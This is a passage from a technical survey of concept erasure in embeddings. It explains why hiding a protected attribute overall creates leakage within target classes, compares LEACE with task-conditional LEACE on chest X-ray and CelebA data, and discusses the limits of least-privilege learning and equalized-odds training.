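Suppose that S and T are binary and that Z has no conditional leakage. The distribution of Z in each group is then a mixture of its distributions for T = 1 and T = 0, weighted by the group's base rate:

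P(z|S = s) = b_s P(z|T = 1) + (1 − b_s) P(z|T = 0).

Subtracting one group from the other gives

P(z|S = 1) − P(z|S = 0) = (b₁ − b₀) [P(z|T = 1) − P(z|T = 0)].

If Z is also independent of S, the left side is zero for every z. When the base rates differ, the bracket must then be zero too, so Z contains no information about T. An embedding that is independent of S but contains information about T must therefore have conditional leakage.

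The same equation gives the leakage that imputation makes unavoidable. If conditional leakage is zero, the best attacker's balanced accuracy exceeds 50% by the base-rate gap times the best target predictor's margin over 50%. With a gap of 0.6, an embedding that predicts T with 90% balanced accuracy lets an attacker predict S with 74% balanced accuracy (50% + 0.6 × 40%).

*An Information Geometric Approach to Fairness With Equalized Odds Constraint* (2025) looks for embeddings with zero conditional leakage that also keep the overall dependence between Z and S below a limit. By the equation above, a tight limit leaves little information about T in the embedding. The paper also assumes that S is related to the input only through T, so any embedding computed from the input alone already has zero conditional leakage. Photographs don't satisfy this assumption, since a picture of a man without a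 beard still shows that he is a man.

The proof requires T to be binary. Suppose T has three values, with shares of 50%, 40% and 10% in one group and 50%, 10% and 40% in the other. An embedding that encodes only whether T has the first value has neither kind of leakage but is still informative about T.

If S and T are independent, Z = T also achieves both goals. Even then, conditional leakage can still be high for a different Z that is independent of S. For example, let S and T be independent fair bits, and let Z record whether they differ (the exclusive or, XOR). Like the agreement bit in the two-bit example, this Z is independent of S but reveals S to anyone who knows T, so conditional leakage is one full bit.

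### The linear version

He and colleagues prove a similar result for linear guardedness, which requires all groups to have the same mean embedding. Suppose a linear score computed from Z has the same average for both groups within each class of T. The overall group averages then differ by the base-rate gap times the difference between the score's averages for T = 1 and T = 0. Linear guardedness makes the overall group averages equal, so the score's averages for T = 1 and T = 0 must also be equal. A linear score that separates the target classes must therefore differ on average between the groups within at least one class. This applies to every linear eraser that achieves guardedness, including SPLINCE, which preserves the covariance with T.

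In the two-bit example, LEACE leaves only the number t − 0.6s, where s and t are S and T recoded as ±1. Among people with T = 1, this number is 0.4 if S = 1 and 1.6 if S = 0. Someone who knows T can recover S from it with a single threshold, even though no linear predictor of S that uses this number alone beats a constant guess.

The theory also predicts how much AUROC a linear predictor of T will lose, based on how the scores of positive and negative examples compare. To equalise the group averages, LEACE has to lower the scores of the group with the higher base rate relative to the other group's. This moves the scores of that group's positives closer to those of the other group's negatives, and the scores of its negatives further from those of the other group's positives. Comparisons within a group don't change.

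Let g be the base-rate gap b₁ − b₀, and let Δ be the distance between the average scores of positive and negative examples in the same group, in standard deviations. If the scores are normally distributed with equal variances, the AUROC for the pairs that move closer falls from Φ(Δ/√2) to Φ((1 − g)Δ/√2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the pairs that move apart, it rises to Φ((1 + g)Δ/√2). The gains can't make up for the losses because the pairs that move apart are rarer. With the two-bit example's proportions and Δ = 2, 64% of pairs move closer and their AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.71, while only 4% move apart and theirs rises to 0.99. The overall AUROC falls from 0.92 to 0.79.

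### Erasing within each target class

He and colleagues propose task-conditional LEACE (TC-LEACE), which removes only the part of the dependence on S that T doesn't explain. Let c₀ and c₁ be the covariances between the original embedding X and S among people with T = 0 and T = 1. Let q be the share of people with T = 1, μ_t the mean embedding for T = t, and ρ_t the share of people with S = 1 in that class. Then

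Cov(X,S) = (1 − q)c₀ + qc₁ + q(1 − q)(ρ₁ − ρ₀)(μ₁ − μ₀).

The last term is the part due to imputation, and it points along the direction that separates the target classes. LEACE deletes the direction of the whole sum. TC-LEACE deletes the directions of c₀ and c₁ and doesn't target the last term. Its formula,

Z = X − W⁻¹ Π W (X − μ),

is the same as that of LEACE, with whitening matrix W and mean μ, except that Π now projects onto the space spanned by Wc₀ and Wc₁. Among linear erasers that make the group means equal within each target class, this one changes the embeddings least.

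In the two-bit example, c₀ and c₁ both point along the coordinate that holds s, and TC-LEACE turns (s, t) into (0.6t, t). The result depends only on T, so it reveals the target and nothing more. The mean squared change is 0.64, less than half the 1.36 under LEACE.

An organisation needs labels for both S and T to fit the eraser, but it can then apply the same formula to every new embedding without labels. The guarantee covers only linear attackers. In real embeddings, a nonlinear attacker may still find information about S within a target class, even if the groups defined by S have the same mean in that class.

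### Audits that miss conditional leakage

A common test compares an attacker's success with what T alone would allow. If there is no conditional leakage, the mixture argument above limits the attacker's AUROC to

½ + |b₁ − b₀|/2,

which He and colleagues call the imputation ceiling. A score above the ceiling is therefore proof of conditional leakage. A score below it proves nothing. In the last row of the two-bit table, an attacker who sees only Z has an AUROC of 0.5, far below the ceiling of 0.8. But an attacker who also knows T can rank people within each target class with an AUROC of 0.875.

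*Privacy-Preserving Deep Joint Source-Channel Coding with In-Loop Concept Erasure* (Eid, Slim and colleagues, 2026) compares how well S can be predicted from the embedding and from T alone. The system compresses images and speech for transmission. While the encoder is training, the system repeatedly fits a separate LEACE eraser for each target class. The receiver then uses a first prediction of T to choose which eraser to apply. On CelebA, with smiling as T and gender as S, the system predicted smiling with 86.2% accuracy. An attacker with the embedding predicted gender with 54.8% accuracy, while someone who knew only whether the person was smiling could reach 58.0%. Eid and colleagues conclude that the embedding reveals no more about gender than the target prediction does.

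That conclusion doesn't follow, because the attacker never received T. The attacker was also weak. Another attacker, which saw only the system's prediction of T, reached 57.4%. The system computes that prediction from the embedding, so a good attacker with the embedding should do at least as well.

### Treatment history in chest X-rays

He and colleagues tested both erasers on 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in Dunedin, New Zealand. T is pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, and S is the presence of a chest tube, which reveals that the patient has had invasive treatment. A hospital might share embeddings to help others detect pneumothorax but not intend to disclose which patients have been treated. Pneumothorax appears in 1,253 of the 1,423 images with a tube (88%) and in 11% of the others. The gap in base rates is 0.77, so the imputation ceiling is 0.886.

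The embeddings come from RAD-DINO, an encoder trained on chest X-rays. The erasers were fitted and the attackers trained and tested on different patients. The attackers were logistic regression and a small neural network, and the table gives the AUROC of whichever did better on validation data.

| AUROC | Original | LEACE | TC-LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tube, attacker without the diagnosis | 0.934 | 0.804 | 0.857 |
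| Tube, attacker with the diagnosis, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |
| Pneumothorax, linear predictor | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Pneumothorax, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |

After LEACE, the attacker without the diagnosis scores below the ceiling, so the embeddings pass the usual comparison, but they still reveal a lot about treatment among patients with the same diagnosis. This comparison would also make TC-LEACE look leakier than LEACE (0.857 against 0.804), although their conditional leakage is practically the same.

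TC-LEACE avoids 76% of the linear predictor's loss. Under LEACE, 0.128 of the 0.176 loss came from comparing patients with and without a tube. Using only the original embeddings, the formula predicted 0.146 for this part. The prediction was too high because LEACE only roughly equalizes the group means for new patients.

LEACE also reduced performance more for treated patients than for untreated ones. The linear predictor originally distinguished treated cases from images with neither pneumothorax nor a tube with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.89 for untreated cases, probably because it used the tube as a clue. LEACE lowered these figures to 0.61 and 0.81, while TC-LEACE lowered them to 0.89 and 0.85. Because TC-LEACE also did better than LEACE on untreated patients, its advantage doesn't come only from keeping the tube as a clue.

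The neural network lost only 0.021 under LEACE, and its pneumothorax score still ranked patients by tube status with an AUROC of 0.880, close to the ceiling. LEACE stopped linear predictors from using the association between diagnosis and treatment, but did not remove it.

Neither LEACE nor TC-LEACE comes close to producing embeddings that reveal only the diagnosis. Fitting the eraser on the same embeddings that the hospital releases helps somewhat. A neural attacker's AUROC among patients with the same diagnosis was then 0.740 after LEACE and 0.655 after TC-LEACE. A linear attacker scored 0.56 and 0.53 in the two diagnosis classes after LEACE, and 0.50 and 0.48 after TC-LEACE, as expected from the theory for TC-LEACE.

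An older defence increased leakage. It calculates the average difference between the embeddings of patients with and without a tube, then subtracts it from the embeddings of those with one. Most of that difference reflects the diagnosis, so the subtraction shifts embeddings according to tube status even when patients have the same diagnosis. For one encoder, BiomedCLIP, this raised a neural attacker's AUROC among patients with the same diagnosis from 0.803 to 0.946.

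These results come from a single pair of attributes, which He and colleagues had explored before fixing their analysis plan. Each test set had only 34 images with a tube and no pneumothorax. The other two encoders showed the same pattern, though conditional leakage was about 0.02 higher with TC-LEACE than with LEACE.

### Eighty-five pairs of facial attributes

He and colleagues repeated the test on CelebA, with 85 pairs of attributes and four general-purpose image encoders, to see how the effects depend on the association between S and T. The base-rate gap ranged from zero to 0.684, the value for smiling and high cheekbones. They held out all photographs of 80% of the people in the dataset until they had fixed their hypotheses.

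After LEACE, a linear attacker had an AUROC of exactly 0.5 on the data used to fit the eraser. But attackers who knew the target attribute T reached average AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.90 within target classes, depending on the encoder. Measured by how far AUROC exceeds 0.5, LEACE left 92 to 97% of the original conditional leakage. This is mainly because of nonlinear attackers, since logistic regression with T reached only 0.58 on one encoder's embeddings, and 0.62 for the most strongly associated third of the attribute pairs.

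Comparisons between groups accounted for 76 to 80% of the performance the linear predictor lost under LEACE. The prediction from the original embeddings explained 92 to 96% of the variation in this part of the loss across pairs. An organisation can therefore estimate how much performance its users' linear predictors will lose before it applies LEACE.

Most of the pairs were weakly associated, so LEACE reduced the linear predictor's AUROC by only 0.011 to 0.014 on average through comparisons between groups. TC-LEACE roughly halved this loss, but the improvement over all pairs wasn't statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. In the most strongly associated third of pairs, where the average gap was 0.23, TC-LEACE avoided about two-thirds of the loss. In the least associated third, it was very slightly worse than LEACE, perhaps because it deletes up to two directions instead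 of one.

### Nothing about any attribute

So far, S has been one attribute chosen in advance. Some privacy researchers have hoped for an embedding that reveals the target and nothing else about the person. They call this least-privilege learning, after the computer security rule that a program should have only the permissions it needs. *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning* (Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues, 2024) formally defines this goal and proves that it is usually impossible.

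They accept that an embedding will reveal whatever T itself reveals, which they call the fundamental leakage of the task. An embedding satisfies the least-privilege principle with parameter γ if, for every attribute S,

P(guessing S from Z and T) / P(guessing S from T) ≤ 2^γ,

where both guesses are the best possible. S can be anything that depends on the input and the label, including attributes that are partly random.

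The theorem assumes that every label has some chance of being correct for every input, as when people disagree about whether a face is attractive. Under this assumption, an embedding that satisfies the principle with parameter γ has at most γ bits of utility, whether utility is measured as I(T;Z) or as the logarithm of the factor by which Z improves the accuracy of guessing T. A useful embedding must therefore let an attacker infer some attribute better than they could from T alone.

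The proof has three steps. The largest possible gain over all attributes is a conditional form of maximal leakage,

log₂ max_t Σ_z max_x p(z|x),

where x ranges over the inputs that can have the label t. By assumption, every input can have every label, so knowing T rules out no inputs and the expression equals the ordinary maximal leakage from X to Z. Maximal leakage is never smaller than I(X;Z), which by the data-processing inequality is never smaller than I(T;Z). The argument for accuracy is the same.

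The attribute in the theorem can be a natural one, such as whether a photograph is mislabeled. Suppose half the photographs in a set appear to show a smile, Z reveals whether each photograph appears to show one, and annotators label 10% of all the photographs contrary to how they look. Z then predicts the label with 90% accuracy instead of 50%, and someone who has both Z and the label can tell which photographs are mislabeled. For identifying mislabeled photographs, this is only a small improvement on guessing that every label is right, which is already 90% accurate.

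The largest gain comes from an artificial attribute with ten equally common values. One value marks the wrongly labelled photographs, and the other nine are assigned at random to the rest. Someone who has only the label can predict this attribute with 10% accuracy. Someone who also has Z can identify all the wrongly labelled photographs and choose among nine values for the rest, which doubles the accuracy to 20%. The theorem guarantees that some attribute like this exists, but not that it is sensitive.

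The theorem needs its assumption about labels because, if the input determines T, the encoder can output T itself, which satisfies the principle with γ = 0. This also suggests a way around the theorem. A service returns a prediction computed from the input, not the true label, so if users agree to reveal that prediction, an embedding that contains only the prediction reveals nothing beyond what they agreed to.

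Stadler and colleagues also conclude that least-privilege learning must lose at least as much utility as local differential privacy, which limits how much the probability of any output can differ between two inputs. They prove that local differential privacy with parameter ε implies the least-privilege principle with γ = ε, so both have the same upper limit on utility. But they may not both reach that limit. In the smile example, the principle with γ = 1 allows the encoder to reveal the look exactly, and a predictor is right 90% of the time. Local differential privacy with ε = 1 requires the encoder to misreport the look a third of the time, which reduces accuracy to 63%.

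### Censoring one attribute at a time

Their experiments are more worrying than the proof, which uses artificial attributes, because they found that ordinary attributes leak too. They trained a small network on about 8,400 face photographs, using each of 12 attributes in turn as the target, and attacked its embeddings with random forests that also received T. For every target, the attacker's gain over T alone on at least one other attribute exceeded the network's gain on its own target. For instance, a network trained to recognise smiles helped the attacker predict whether a person was white.

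They then used adversarial training to hide whichever attribute had leaked most. That attribute leaked less, but another leaked more, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect. They also trained an encoder to predict income on the Adult census data, using Roy and Boddeti's maximum-entropy method. They tested four attributes (age, education, race and sex), and the attacker's gain exceeded the encoder's utility for two of them.

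The theorem shows only that some attribute must leak, so it doesn't predict the whack-a-mole effect, in which hiding one attribute makes another leak more. The comparison between gains also depends on how common each attribute is. If 80% of people have the target attribute, even a perfect predictor gains only 0.32 bits over always guessing "yes", whereas an attacker can gain a full bit on an evenly split attribute that T doesn't help predict.

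The theorem doesn't rule out protecting one named attribute, because it concerns the worst attribute. An embedding can satisfy I(S;Z|T) = 0 for gender while leaking information about age, so a company that has hidden gender can't infer that its embeddings protect other attributes.

### Training for conditional independence

An encoder can also learn to hide S within each target class. Zhao and colleagues, in their 2019 paper on conditional learning, replaced the usual discriminator with two, one for people with T = 0 and one for people with T = 1. With optimal discriminators and ordinary cross-entropy, such an encoder maximises

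I(T;Z) − λ I(S;Z|T).

In the two-bit example, Z = T achieves full utility at zero conditional leakage, so it is optimal for every λ.

For predictions, zero conditional leakage means equalized odds, a fairness criterion that requires both groups to have the same true and false positive rates. If Z is independent of S within each target class, so is every prediction computed from Z. Unlike demographic parity, equalized odds allows a perfect predictor even when the groups' base rates differ.

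It does allow a parity gap. When both groups have the same true and false positive rates, the formula behind Matsui Smola and Smola's limit gives a gap of

|b₁ − b₀| × |true positive rate − false positive rate|,

so it is never larger than the base-rate gap. The difference between the groups' overall error rates is the base-rate gap times the difference between the false positive and false negative rates. Zhao and colleagues wanted to equalise the overall error rates too, so they gave both target classes equal weight in the target predictor's loss, which discourages one kind of error from becoming much more common than the other.

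On Adult, the paper's method reduced the difference between men's and women's error rates almost to zero at the largest penalty, while other methods left a difference of about 12 points. The groups' total error rose a good deal, which the paper attributes to the equal weighting, since only about a quarter of the people have high incomes. On the more balanced COMPAS data, its method lost the least accuracy of the fair methods compared.

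Conditional hiding reduced accuracy very little in the tests by Parikh and colleagues, but it can reduce accuracy more when the input leaves doubt about T. Suppose T's base rates are 80% and 20% in two equally large groups, and the input reveals the group and the result of a test for T that is right 70% of the time. The most accurate predictor ignores the test and goes by the group, which is right 80% of the time. The most accurate predictor that satisfies equalized odds follows the test and is right 70% of the time. Under demographic parity, no predictor is right more than about 60% of the time.

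### Is inference through the target acceptable?

The same training method can often hide S either overall or within target classes. In *Deep Fair Learning* (2025), for example, the user switches between the two by changing the penalty but not the network. The choice depends on who will have the embedding and what they may learn from T.

A recipient who already knows T can impute S from it whatever the encoder does, so the encoder can control only conditional leakage. This happens when a hospital shares X-ray embeddings together with the diagnoses. Hiding S overall could then increase what the recipient learns. In the two-bit example, the total rises from 0.278 to 0.600 bits.

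Unlike someone who already knows T, a thief who steals embeddings without labels learns something new about S even if Z = T. That information comes only through T, but it may do just as much harm. Someone who agrees to have a photograph rated for attractiveness may not expect the rating to give clues about their gender. If that inference is unacceptable, the encoder has to hide S overall, at a loss of utility. T may also have to stay hidden from anyone who obtains the embedding, because hiding S overall creates leakage conditional on T.

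In fairness problems, the choice depends on whether differences in T justify different treatment and whether the labels are correct. Equalized odds assumes the recorded labels are correct. If past assessors wrongly rejected qualified people in one group, a predictor that reproduces their decisions satisfies equalized odds perfectly while still rejecting qualified people in that group.
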